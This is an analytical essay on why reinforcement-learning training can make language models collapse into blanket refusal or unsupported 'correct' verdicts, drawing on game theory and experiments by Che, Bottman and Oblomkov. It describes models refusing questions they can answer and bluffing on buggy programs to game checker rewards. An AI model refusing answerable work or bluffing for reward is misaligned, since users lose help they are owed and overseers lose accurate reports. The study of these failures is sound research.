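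For safe responses, the most doubtful assumption is that error rates are fixed. The experiments flipped verdicts on all incorrect solutions at the same rate, but a real checker's mistakes cluster. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and, on average, only 5 percent of incorrect responses, but always accepts one rare, incorrect stock reply. The overall index $J$ is 0.85, well above zero. Treated as a separate arm, however, the stock reply earns 1 against 0.9 for a correct answer, so it wins. As it spreads, it makes up a growing share of the incorrect responses, the false-positive rate climbs from 5 percent towards 100, and $J$ falls from 0.85 towards −0.1. Bottman and Oblomkov cite experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which systematic false positives caused collapses that the overall error rates did not predict. A developer who wants to use the sign rule as a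 warning should therefore compute the payoff of each likely safe response separately, since an average over all bad responses can hide one that earns more than a correct answer.

Fixed rates also leave out improvement through practice. With a working checker, the model's attempts tend to become more accurate during training, but only while it is still making them, so the payoff gap depends on the answer rate.

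## Is the safe response a risk-dominant equilibrium?

When the payoff of attempting depends on the answer rate, training can have two stable end points, where the model either always attempts or never does. Game theorists study which of several stable outcomes a group will reach, and their term "risk-dominant equilibrium" can describe some cases of blanket refusal. The term has a precise meaning that comes from games between several players, and it fits only some of the ways a model can collapse.

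### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses a version of this game to study cooperation between learning agents. In that version, each hunter gets 5 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter loses 5, and a hare hunter gets 2 whatever the other does.

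A hunter does better hunting stag if the other hunts stag (5 against 2), and better hunting hare if the other hunts hare (2 against −5). The game therefore has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice and neither gains by switching alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking such equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff, and here it is the joint stag hunt. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to choose either option. Against such an opponent, stag yields $(5-5)/2=0$ on average and hare yields 2, so hunting hare is risk-dominant.

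Risk dominance also says something about learning. Suppose that a share $x$ of a large population hunts stag and that hunters meet at random. Stag then pays $5x-5(1-x)=10x-5$ on average, which is more than 2 only if $x$ is above 0.7. Under the replicator equation,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(10x-7),$$

so the stag share rises from any starting point above 0.7 and falls from any starting point below it. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. Stag's basin runs from 0.7 to 1 and hare's from 0 to 0.7.

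*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the tipping point for any game of this kind as $\ell/(g+\ell)$, where $g$ is how much more stag earns than hare when the partner hunts stag (here 3), and $\ell$ is how much less it earns when the partner does not (here 7). The tipping point is above one half exactly when $\ell$ exceeds $g$, which is also the condition for hare to be risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore the one with the larger basin.

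A risk-dominant action need not be cautious. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, give an example in which action A pays 16 or 0, depending on the other player, and action B pays 7 or 8. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, A averages 8 and B averages 7.5, so A is risk-dominant even though it can pay nothing. If the players are risk-averse and value money by its square root, A is worth 2 on average and B about 2.74, so B becomes risk-dominant. Group-relative training with mean-only advantages responds to average rewards, so the first comparison applies.

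Two results from 1993 are the main reason to expect a population to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In one, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a finite population whose members usually choose the best reply to what the others are doing but occasionally make a mistake. If 100 hunters with the payoffs above all hunt stag, about 30 mistakes bring the stag share down to 0.7, where hare becomes the best reply, and the share then falls to zero. The opposite change takes about 70 mistakes. When mistakes are rare, 70 are far less likely than 30, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Mohammadi and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the population's attitude to risk. In their model, a greater appetite for risk favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and a greater aversion to it favours the equilibrium with the better worst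 case.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached the same equilibrium with a model in which each player receives a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. A hunter whose reading makes stag look hopeless will hunt hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose reading is slightly more favourable to stag knows the other may have received the hopeless one, and so hunts hare too. The same reasoning then applies to still more favourable readings. As the errors shrink towards zero, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains.

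### The argument for refusal

Applied to a language model, the argument is that sampled responses compete like members of a population, that this competition has two stable outcomes in which either all responses attempt the task or all refuse, and that training ends in refusal because refusal has the larger basin of attraction.

The first premise is a good approximation, since group-relative updates raise the share of responses that score above the average, much as in the replicator equation. The rest of the argument is unproven, and as of December 2026 no published paper appears to prove that refusal is risk-dominant under GRPO. Rad and colleagues come closest with their winner-takes-all model of imperfect checkers, but in that model the starting shares affect only which correct solution prevails.

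The most serious objection is that a single learner with fixed payoffs isn't playing a coordination game. In a stag hunt, the payoff for hunting stag depends on what the other hunter does. But on one prompt with a fixed success rate, the average payoff of an attempt doesn't depend on the other samples in the group. The group's mean reward does depend on them, but subtracting it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, so the differences between rewards stay the same.

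If abstaining earns a higher reward than attempting, it does so however often the model attempts, which makes it strictly dominant in game-theoretic terms. Its basin of attraction includes every starting point except the one where the model always attempts. Risk dominance doesn't apply here because it compares stable outcomes, and abstaining is the only one.

Slow learning can look like a second stable outcome. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy that chooses directly among success (reward 1), a fallback (intermediate reward) and error (reward 0). Runs that start with a low probability of success get stuck near pure fallback or pure error. But the rewards are fixed, so gradient ascent with exact gradients would eventually concentrate the policy on success, which has the highest reward.

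The replicator equation shows how misleading the early part of such a run can be. Let the fallback pay 0.7, and start with 1 percent success, 49 percent fallback and 50 percent error. At time $t$ the three shares are in the proportion

$$0.01e^{t} : 0.49e^{0.7t} : 0.5.$$

The fallback climbs to about 89 percent by time 5, and success overtakes it only at time 13. Someone who stopped the run at time 5 would conclude that it had collapsed. The ordinary gradient, which is slower near the extremes, can take far longer to recover, and a run with finite groups may stop sampling successes. A logged refusal rate of 90 percent is therefore weak evidence that refusal is stable.

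### When attempting pays more the more often it happens

The objection fails if the payoff of an attempt rises with the answer rate. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let a successful attempt pay 1 and let attempts succeed with probability $0.3+0.6x$, because a model that attempts more often keeps in better practice. The safe response pays 0.7 for certain. The replicator equation becomes

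$$\dot x=x(1-x)(0.6x-0.4).$$

| Answer rate $x$ | Success rate | Payoff gap | Answer rate then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.28 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.10 | falls |
| 2/3 | 0.70 | 0 | stays, but any disturbance moves it away |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | +0.08 | rises |
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.20 | stays |

This has the structure of a stag hunt. The reward for an attempt is 0.9 when the model always attempts and 0.3 when it almost never does. At an answer rate of one half, the reward is the average of the two, 0.6. The safe response is risk-dominant because its reward of 0.7 is higher than that average. Universal attempting is payoff-dominant because 0.9 is higher than 0.7. Both outcomes are stable, but the safe one has the larger basin of attraction, covering two thirds of the range of answer rates.

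Even when the safe response is risk-dominant, as it is here, training doesn't have to end in it. A run that starts at an answer rate of 0.75 ends with the model always attempting an answer. If the reward for the safe response is 0.55 instead, attempting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the tipping point falls to about 0.42, but a run that starts at 0.35 still ends in the safe response.

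In a noiseless run, the outcome depends on whether the starting answer rate is above or below the tipping point. Risk dominance depends only on whether the tipping point is above or below one half. It would help predict the outcome if starting rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they aren't. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on the easier of their two logic tasks gave the honest verdict on 99 percent of the problems at stake. The 7-billion-parameter model of Che and colleagues initially answered only about half of the questions within its ability.

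Noise restores the forecast for Kandori, Mailath and Rob because their hunters keep making mistakes at the same rate even when the whole population agrees. The randomness in group-relative training comes mainly from sampling, so it fades as the policy becomes more uniform. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes this noise with an equation from population genetics. For two options, its size is proportional to $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, where $x$ is the probability of one option, so it is zero when the policy always picks the same one. In that analysis, sampling noise makes GRPO drift among equally rewarded solutions until it settles on one or a few of them. A model that attempts once in a thousand samples will produce an attempt in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so it rarely has a chance to move away from the safe response.

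The classical result also describes where a population spends its time in the very long run, but training runs often last only a few hundred steps. An entropy bonus could supply more persistent variation, but it also changes the objective and therefore the stable outcomes. Carlsson and van Damme's argument applies even less well because it depends on players reasoning about each other's information, which samples from one policy don't do.

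The learning rule might also affect which outcome training reaches. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) compares gradient descent with replicator dynamics in symmetric two-player, two-option coordination games. Averaged over random starting points, gradient descent gives a higher total payoff if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Otherwise, replicator dynamics does better.

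Their theorem concerns two separate learners, each with its own starting point. To apply it to the illustration, suppose two models train together and each one's success rate depends on the other's answer rate. With random starting answer rates, both models end up attempting every question in about 26 percent of cases under replicator dynamics and about 22 percent under gradient descent.

If both models start at the same rate, however, they stay equal, and the tipping point is two thirds under either rule. A single model sampled against itself is always in this position. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the choice between these rules changes which outcome GRPO reaches. (The gradient descent in the theorem also acts on the probabilities themselves, whereas a language model's training acts on the log-odds.)

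### The race between practice and crowding out

Bottman and Oblomkov used their lottery control to test whether practice changes the outcome on the Datalog problems, where the safe response is an unsupported claim. Unlike the checker, the lottery rewarded attempts at random, so better attempts were no more likely to be rewarded. At the start of training, the checker and the lottery rewarded attempts equally often, so attempting had the same average payoff and risk under both. Any prediction based only on those starting payoffs, including one from risk dominance, must therefore be the same for both.

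The experimenters did nine pairs of runs, each with one checker run and one lottery run, below the threshold, where the safe response initially gets more reward. With the checker, five runs survived, two were inconclusive and two collapsed. With the lottery, all nine collapsed. If the choice of reward made no difference, a survival gap at least this large in the checker's favour would occur about 1.5 percent of the time.

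The quality of the attempts explains the difference. Where attempts remained common, their success rate ended at 77 percent in lottery runs, the same as before training, and at 86 and 87 percent in the matching checked runs. Little of this increase came from giving up on hard problems, which can also raise the success rate. In the checked runs at a starting ratio $pr/b$ of 0.95, the success rate of attempts rose by 12 percentage points, about 11 from better answers and about 1 from dropping the problems the model failed.

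Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between getting better at the task and ceasing to attempt it. Below the threshold, safe responses replace attempts, but each remaining attempt gives the model practice. If the success rate rises enough while attempts are still common, attempting earns more reward on average than the safe response and recovers. If attempts run out first, the collapse is permanent.

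In all four checked runs at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then climbed back to between 68 and 85 percent by step 160. The tipping-point illustration can't produce this recovery. In it, the answer rate alone determines the direction of change, so without noise, a run that starts to fall keeps falling. The illustration needs at least one more variable, and the model's skill is an obvious candidate.

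Bottman and Oblomkov built a model of the race in which skill grows in proportion to the share of attempts, up to a limit. They fitted the model's three constants to runs well away from the threshold, then used it to predict the runs just below the threshold.

| Model trained | Starting $pr/b$ | Predicted chance that a checked run survives | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
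| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 1 of 2 |
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.92 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0 of 3 |

For the depth-2 model, the outcome is uncertain only at starting ratios from about 0.92 to 0.95, where it can depend on chance. The two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, and the one that survived had first fallen further than the other.

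The experimenters refitted the model to other depth-3 runs and recorded its prediction for the three runs at a ratio of 0.92 before they finished. None of the three survived, but this is weak support for the model because the simple rule that every run below 1 collapses gives the same prediction. The experimenters also recorded a more demanding prediction, that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs even while losing. Every checked run did so from step 60 on. At step 160, the checked runs were 20 to 47 percent honest, with one low enough to count as collapsed, while the lottery runs were at 0.2 percent or less.

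These numbers also indicate when a second stable outcome exists. At a starting ratio of 0.95, practice raised the ratio to about 1.06, so a practised model earned more by attempting. From a start of 0.80, the same improvement would raise the ratio only to about 0.9. The safe response would still earn more, so converging to it wouldn't be a collapse in the strict sense. If 87 percent is roughly the best success rate practice can achieve on this task, universal attempting is a second stable outcome only for starting ratios between about 0.89 and 1. In the lower part of that range, runs would end in the safe response even though a practised model would earn more by attempting.

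Risk dominance isn't well defined in such a race because it requires a single payoff for attempting when the model attempts half the time, and that payoff depends on how much the model has practised. At a starting ratio of 0.95, an attempt is worth 0.95 times the safe payoff to an unpractised model and about 1.06 times to a practised one, so the risk-dominant action changes during training. A better description is a rested rising bandit, the machine-learning term for an option whose payoff rises when the learner chooses it and otherwise stays the same. This description also suggests a remedy, giving attempts a head start.

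It is unclear how far this applies to refusal. Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention run at a ratio of 0.94 kept answering, as expected if answering improves fast enough to win the race, but they ran no lottery for abstention. The effect should also be weaker when practice can't raise the chance of success, as with questions about facts the model never learned.

### When samples vote

Rewarding agreement with the majority does create a coordination game among sampled responses, because each response's reward depends directly on the others in its group. Some methods use this reward to train without known answers.

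Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Suppose three answers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The average reward is $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$, so only the first answer scores above average, and training reinforces it whether or not it is correct. Hwang and Hwang prove that, with too little exploration, almost every run settles on the answer that started out most common.

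Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten's criteria for ranking equilibria, helps predict which answer wins. Full agreement earns the same reward on any answer, so none is payoff-dominant. With two answers, the tipping point is one half, so neither is risk-dominant. The winner depends only on the answers' starting shares.

Experiments show a more extreme collapse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. With rewards of this kind, accuracy often improved at first and then fell sharply. At the same time, the final answers became less varied, until the model gave the same one to whole batches of different problems. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports a related pattern on three training sets, where entropy and response length dropped early under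 a majority reward and stayed low. Adding a reward for novelty allowed both to recover.

Ye and colleagues also tested a remedy that supports the coordination account. They kept a reward for agreement but blocked updates to the tokens of the final answer, so that training could change only the reasoning before it, and training remained stable. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4 percent for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 43.9 percent for training with known answers.

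A shared answer wins in these experiments, but the same reward could favour refusal if the vote counted "I don't know" as an answer. Suppose a language model abstains in 30 percent of samples and spreads the rest evenly over seven answers. It usually attempts the problem, but abstention is still its most common single response, at 30 percent against 10 percent for each answer, so abstention would take over in Hwang and Hwang's model.

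A fixed reward for abstaining can turn the vote into an exact stag hunt. Suppose the model always gives the same answer when it attempts, each attempt earns the share of other samples that agree with it, and abstaining earns 0.6. An attempt then earns $x$, so the tipping point is 0.6. Blanket abstention is the risk-dominant equilibrium in this case, even though universal attempting earns 1. A run that starts at an answer rate of 0.7 will still end in universal attempting, because it starts above the tipping point.

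### Collapse without a coordination game

Che and colleagues explain collapse to abstention without an opponent, a vote or a race. Their explanation depends on three conditions: answering every question loses score on average, the prompts share one bounded internal signal that governs whether the model answers, and abstaining is an action the policy itself chooses. In the class of models they analyse, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

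Their forced-answer tests also count against lost practice as a general explanation. Accuracy on abandoned questions was at least 94 percent, so attempting them would have earned more reward on average than abstaining at any wrong-answer penalty below about 15. The pressure to abstain must therefore have come from other questions.

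## How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

Training on one question can change a model's response to another because the model uses the same weights for both. The simplest comparison is with a learner that has separate parameters for each question.

### A separate setting for each prompt

Suppose that a policy stored one adjustable number for each prompt, the log-odds $z$ of answering it, and that training could change each number independently. Che and colleagues prove that such a learner doesn't collapse. Let $x$ again be the answer rate, and let $m=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$ be the average gain from answering instead of abstaining. A KL anchor of strength $\beta$ pulls $z$ back towards its starting value $z_0$. Under the ordinary gradient,

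$$\dot z = x(1-x)\,\bigl[\,m-\beta(z-z_0)\,\bigr].$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is positive, so $z$ settles where the bracket is zero, at $z^*=z_0+m/\beta$.

With $\lambda=4.5$, Chow's threshold is about 0.818. A question that the model gets right 95 percent of the time has $m=0.725$, so an anchor of 0.01 lets the log-odds of answering rise by 72.5, and the model practically always answers. A question it gets right 25 percent of the time has $m=-3.125$, and the model practically never answers. The anchor causes wrong choices between answering and refusing only very near the threshold. If the model starts by answering 88 percent of the time, its only mistakes are to keep answering questions that it gets right between about 81.5 and 81.8 percent of the time.

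Blanket refusal therefore can't come from the reward for each question taken separately. Training on some questions must also change the probability of refusing others, which can happen because a language model computes that probability from the same weights for every prompt.

### Three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues model the connection with a small shared readout. The log-odds of answering are

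$$z = c_0 + c_1\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's internal evidence about the question. The bias $c_0$ and the gain $c_1$ are the same for all questions. Raising or lowering $c_0$ makes the model more or less willing to answer everything, while $c_1$ lets it treat questions differently.

This readout is the shared, bounded signal in their three conditions for collapse. The other two conditions are that answering every question loses score and that abstaining is one of the actions the model can take. Abstaining matters because a refused question provides no information about whether the answer would have been right. One proposed remedy therefore requires the model to always answer and report its confidence, so that it keeps receiving this information.

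A mixture of two question types shows how the shared bias does its damage. Let 20 percent of the questions be easy and 80 percent hard, with $\lambda=4.5$:

| | Easy | Hard | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Average gain from answering | +0.725 | −3.125 | −2.355 |

The best policy answers the easy questions, refuses the hard ones and earns $0.2\times0.725=0.145$ per question. Answering everything earns −2.355, and refusing everything earns 0. If the model starts by answering both types at the same rate $x$, training on this reward changes the shared bias at the rate $-2.355\,x(1-x)$. The bias falls, and the answer rate on easy questions falls with it, even though answering each easy question earns more than refusing it.

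Even weak sharing is enough to make the answer rate on easy questions start to fall. Let $s$ be the effect that a push from the hard questions has on the easy ones, relative to the effect of an equal push from the easy questions themselves. It is 0 if the two groups have separate settings and 1 if a shared bias is the only setting. The easy questions push their own answer rate up with strength $0.2\times0.725=0.145$, and the hard ones push it down with strength $0.8\times3.125\,s=2.5s$, so the rate initially falls if $s$ is above about 0.06.

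A model that is already confident on the easy questions is less protected against the spread of refusal. Suppose it answers them 99 percent of the time and the hard ones 50 percent of the time. The factor $x(1-x)$ is 0.0099 for easy questions and 0.25 for hard ones, so a spillover of only 0.002 is enough to spread refusal to the easy questions. Easy questions rarely produce a group containing both an answer and a refusal, and without that contrast they provide no training signal to counter the spillover.

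Easy questions could also be protected from refusal by making them more than about 81 percent of the mixture, or by setting the penalty below about 0.64. Answering every question would then raise the score. But a shared bias would push the model towards answering the hard questions too, and it would guess where it should abstain.

The bound on $\phi$ mainly affects how long the collapse lasts. Suppose training has driven $c_0$ down to −10. Since $\phi$ never exceeds 1, $c_1$ must grow past 10 before the model is more likely to answer than refuse on any question. Without the bound, it would reach that point at a much smaller $c_1$ on questions with strong enough evidence. In Che and colleagues' simulations, a version with an unbounded readout had recovered the best policy by time 10,000, while a bounded one with weak evidence was still more likely to refuse than answer on every question at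 time 10 million.

In those simulations, half the questions had a 90 percent chance of success and half had a 20 percent chance. At $\lambda=4.5$, the best policy would have answered between 3.5 and 46.9 percent of the questions, depending on how well the internal evidence separated the two types. When the trained policy always took its more likely option, it answered none of the questions at any of the three levels of evidence tested. At $\lambda=1$, the threshold of 0.5 is below the average chance of success, 0.55, and no collapse occurred.

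It is uncertain how often real training meets the condition on blanket answering. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard of factual questions with an error penalty of 1. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. They argue that if a model scores below zero on such questions, training on them would at first push it towards refusal. They assume that the model refuses whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff, and they call this the least rigorous step in their argument. Developers can also choose easier questions. Two earlier projects trained with a penalty of 1 and avoided runaway refusal. Che and colleagues find it plausible that this was because blanket answering was not a losing policy on the projects' data.

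### The experiment on factual questions

To test the mechanism in a real language model, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short questions from the public collections TriviaQA and PopQA. They chose the mix of questions so that answering every question would be a losing strategy. On 80 percent of the questions, the starting model was right 15 to 35 percent of the time, and on the other 20 percent it was right at least 90 percent of the time. Chow's threshold was 0.818, as in the example above.

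The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. The experimenters allowed only two tokens in that position, one to begin an answer and one to refuse, and a refusal ended the response. They could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and a KL anchor.

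They then followed 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training:

| Seed | Median answer probability after 10 steps | After 8,000 steps | Questions certified as still within the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0000005 | 461 of 500 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.000016 | 433 of 500 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0000004 | 432 of 500 |

The median had started at 1.000. In forced-answer tests, the model still got these questions right 94 to 97 percent of the time on average. To be certified, a question had to pass the test at every check up to the end of training. At step 10, when the median had already collapsed, at least 486 of the 500 questions passed in every seed, so the model had forgotten little by the time it stopped answering.

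The collapse required the reward signal from the hard questions. In control runs with the same questions and random numbers, the experimenters set the hard questions' reward advantages to zero but kept those questions' contribution to the KL anchor, so they removed only the reward signal. The median answer probability on the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three seeds. Dividing by the standard deviation was not necessary for the collapse, since neither the collapsed runs nor the controls used it.

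Grading errors don't explain the result either. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct ones, for instance when the model used an alternative name. Correcting for this raised accuracy on the hard questions from 23 percent to 30–35 percent. Average accuracy over the mixture rose to about 46 percent, still far below the 82 percent that blanket answering needs.

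The experiment shows that the mechanism can drive a real model to blanket refusal, but not how often this happens. It used short questions, a deliberately unfavourable training mixture, and a single designated symbol for refusal. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, came from the same Qwen2.5 family and was tested with one seed. It also collapsed within ten steps, while the answer probability in its control run rose from 0.56 to 0.93 over the same steps. The collapsed model recovered on many questions thousands of steps later.

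### Measuring the spillover

Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly questions affect each other in their tasks, where the safe response is an unsupported claim. In the code task, the answer "correct" is always rewarded, even though it is a bluff when the program has a bug. It is the right answer when the program works, so training on working programs strengthens the same answer that the model uses to bluff.

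Their calculation follows one training step. Let $h_i$ be the probability of the verdict "buggy" on program $i$, and $z_i$ its log-odds. A group of $n$ responses to that program pushes $z_i$ with an average strength of

$$P_i=(n-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\times(\text{average reward of “buggy”}-\text{average reward of “correct”}).$$

To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds on any other program $j$ by

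$$\Delta z_j\approx\eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla z_i,\nabla z_j\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla z_i$ lists how much each weight affects the verdict on program $i$. The inner product $\langle\nabla z_i,\nabla z_j\rangle$ is large when the two verdicts depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they have no weights in common.

Bottman and Oblomkov then replace the individual inner products with averages within and between the two classes of program. With this simplification, a step makes the model more honest on buggy programs exactly when

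$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=s\,\frac{W_o\,d}{W_t\,b}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a valid demonstration of a bug and $b$ is the reward for the bluff. The success rate $\tilde p$ gives most weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Adding up $h_i(1-h_i)$ for every program in a class measures how undecided the model is on that class. The total is $W_t$ for the buggy programs and $W_o$ for the correct ones. On a correct program, the right verdict earns $d$ more than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ is the spillover from the earlier example, now defined as the average inner product between the classes divided by the average inner product within the buggy class.

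Without spillover, $\kappa$ is zero and the condition reduces to the payoff comparison for a single prompt. In the earlier mixture of questions, easy questions are the class at stake and hard questions are the other class. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward means that abstaining earns $b=4.5$ and a correct answer earns $r=5.5$, so the ratio for easy questions is $0.95\times5.5/4.5\approx1.16$. If the model starts equally undecided on every question, $\kappa=s\times4\times3.125/4.5\approx2.8s$. With full spillover, the ratio would have to exceed 3.8 for the answer rate to rise, but even perfect accuracy on easy questions would give only 1.22.

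To estimate $s$ on code, Bottman and Oblomkov split the buggy programs into two random halves and computed the average gradient of the verdict's log-odds for each half and for the correct programs. They divided the inner product between the buggy and correct programs' average gradients by the inner product between those of the two buggy halves. Using two halves avoids comparing any gradient with itself. They used the same method on Datalog, the logic task.

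| Starting model | Coupling $s$ | $\kappa$ | Starting ratio $pr/b$ needed for an immediate rise in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.89 | 0.92 | about 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 2.1 |
| Datalog, depth 2 | 1.03 | about 2.7 | about 3.7 |

The last column uses the plain success rate $p$, which on code is slightly higher than $\tilde p$. A coupling near 1 means an update moves the verdict on both classes almost equally, as a single shared bias would. This supports the assumption behind Che and colleagues' model, but the evidence comes from verdicts about programs and logic problems, and neither paper reports a measurement of $s$ for abstention.

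### The early dip

The spillover fades during training. The model soon learns to call nearly all correct programs correct, so their groups stop containing both verdicts, $W_o$ shrinks, and $\kappa$ falls. A run whose ratio is between 1 and $1+\kappa$ at the start should therefore lose honesty at first and regain it later, provided some attempts remain after the initial loss.

On the depth-2 logic problems, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 followed this pattern. The model gave the honest verdict on 99 percent of the problems in question before training, 84 to 94 percent at the first evaluations, and 94 to 98 percent at the end. The drop was much larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, Phi-3.5-mini's rate of calling buggy programs buggy fell from 65 to 7 percent and had recovered only to 49 percent after 200 steps.

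The timing fits the explanation fairly well. In five runs on the logic problems, $1+\kappa$ fell to the payoff ratio between steps 11 and 18, but honesty didn't start rising until steps 29 to 34. For some of the intervening steps, $1+\kappa$ and the payoff ratio were nearly equal, so the push was weak. The optimizer, Adam, also uses a running average of past gradients, which prolongs the early push towards bluffing. With that average included, the predicted turn is within four to eight steps of the observed one.

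A more direct test removes the correct programs from training, which makes $\kappa$ zero. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen code model then called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26 percent when it trained on both classes. As in Che and colleagues' control, removing the other class's influence prevented the fall. However, training no longer rewarded the model for rightly answering "correct", and by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. This test was run only once.

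### When paying more for honesty backfires

Spillover also runs from the buggy programs to the correct ones. If the reward for demonstrating a bug is high enough, the push towards "buggy" overwhelms the correct programs' own push the other way. With $s'$ for the coupling in this direction, that happens when

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\frac{W_o\,d}{s'\,W_t\,b}.$$

For both code models, the measured couplings put this ceiling at a starting ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. Bottman and Oblomkov trained each model once below it and once above it:

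| Model and ratio $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, before and after | Correct programs called correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 2 | 66% → 74% | 80% → 79% |
| Qwen coder, 3 | 66% → 93% | 80% → 45% |
| Phi, 2 | 65% → 66% | 74% → 78% |
| Phi, 3 | 65% → 87% | 74% → 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models became much better at flagging bugs and much worse at recognizing working code. Recognition was even worse earlier in training, when the Qwen model labeled only 13 percent of correct programs as correct. There was only one run on each side of the ceiling, so its location is known only roughly.

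On these tasks, the ceiling is barely above the ratio at which the dip disappears, so almost no ratio makes honesty rise from the first step without harming performance on the other class. The predicted ceiling is higher on the depth-2 logic problems, at about 4, because the right verdict on the other class earns more than the bluff and is therefore harder to displace. Runs there at ratios up to 3 did little damage.

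For abstention, the equivalent mistake would be to favor answering so strongly that the model also answers questions it should decline. The GSM8K runs are consistent with spillover in both directions. At the harshest penalty, answering every problem lost points on average, which could explain why the model abstained even on problems it had always solved. At penalties below the critical value, it kept answering most problems on which its chance of being correct was too low to justify an answer. A simpler possible explanation for the low-penalty result is that the starting model abstained on only 2 percent of problems, so training had few abstentions to reinforce.

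Abstention rates differed between problems in the run with a penalty of 2.9. The model abstained on 11 percent of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, but on only 1 percent of those it had solved more often.

### Knowledge that survives the collapse

Forced answers show that a model that refuses can still produce the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov looked for similar evidence inside models that had collapsed to a false claim. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a logic problem's goal followed from its facts and rules. The probe was 99 percent accurate on the depth-2 problems. They then applied it unchanged to ten trained models that almost always claimed the goal followed.

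In those models, the probe still scored a problem whose goal followed higher than one whose goal did not in 92 to 99 percent of random pairs. The activations therefore still contained the information, in nearly the same direction. But the scores of problems whose goals did not follow had shifted upwards, so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98 percent of them. A shared shift like this would change the model's verdict while preserving most of the distinction between problems. In models that had ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the original cutoff was still 91 to 99.6 percent accurate.

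The probe alone can't show that a model uses this information when it chooses its answer, and Bottman and Oblomkov read the activations only at the last token of the prompt. Che and colleagues' forced answers are stronger evidence on whether the model uses the information, because the model itself had to produce them. They also concern refusal directly.

### From a designated choice to ordinary refusals

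Neither paper tested refusals written in the model's own words. Che and colleagues' runs used a single symbol for refusal, and the GSM8K runs used a fixed phrase on the last line. A model that declines in ordinary prose has no single point in its output where it chooses to refuse, and it may use different internal signals for ignorance, danger and unclear instructions.

There is still good reason to expect refusals to spread more easily than correct answers, because "I don't know" can be the same response to every question, while the right answer usually differs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, studied this kind of spillover in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They took one training step on an action in one situation and measured how the probabilities of actions in other situations changed. The probabilities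 changed most when the action was the same. They were concerned with pointless repetitions, which persisted through training even though they appeared more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

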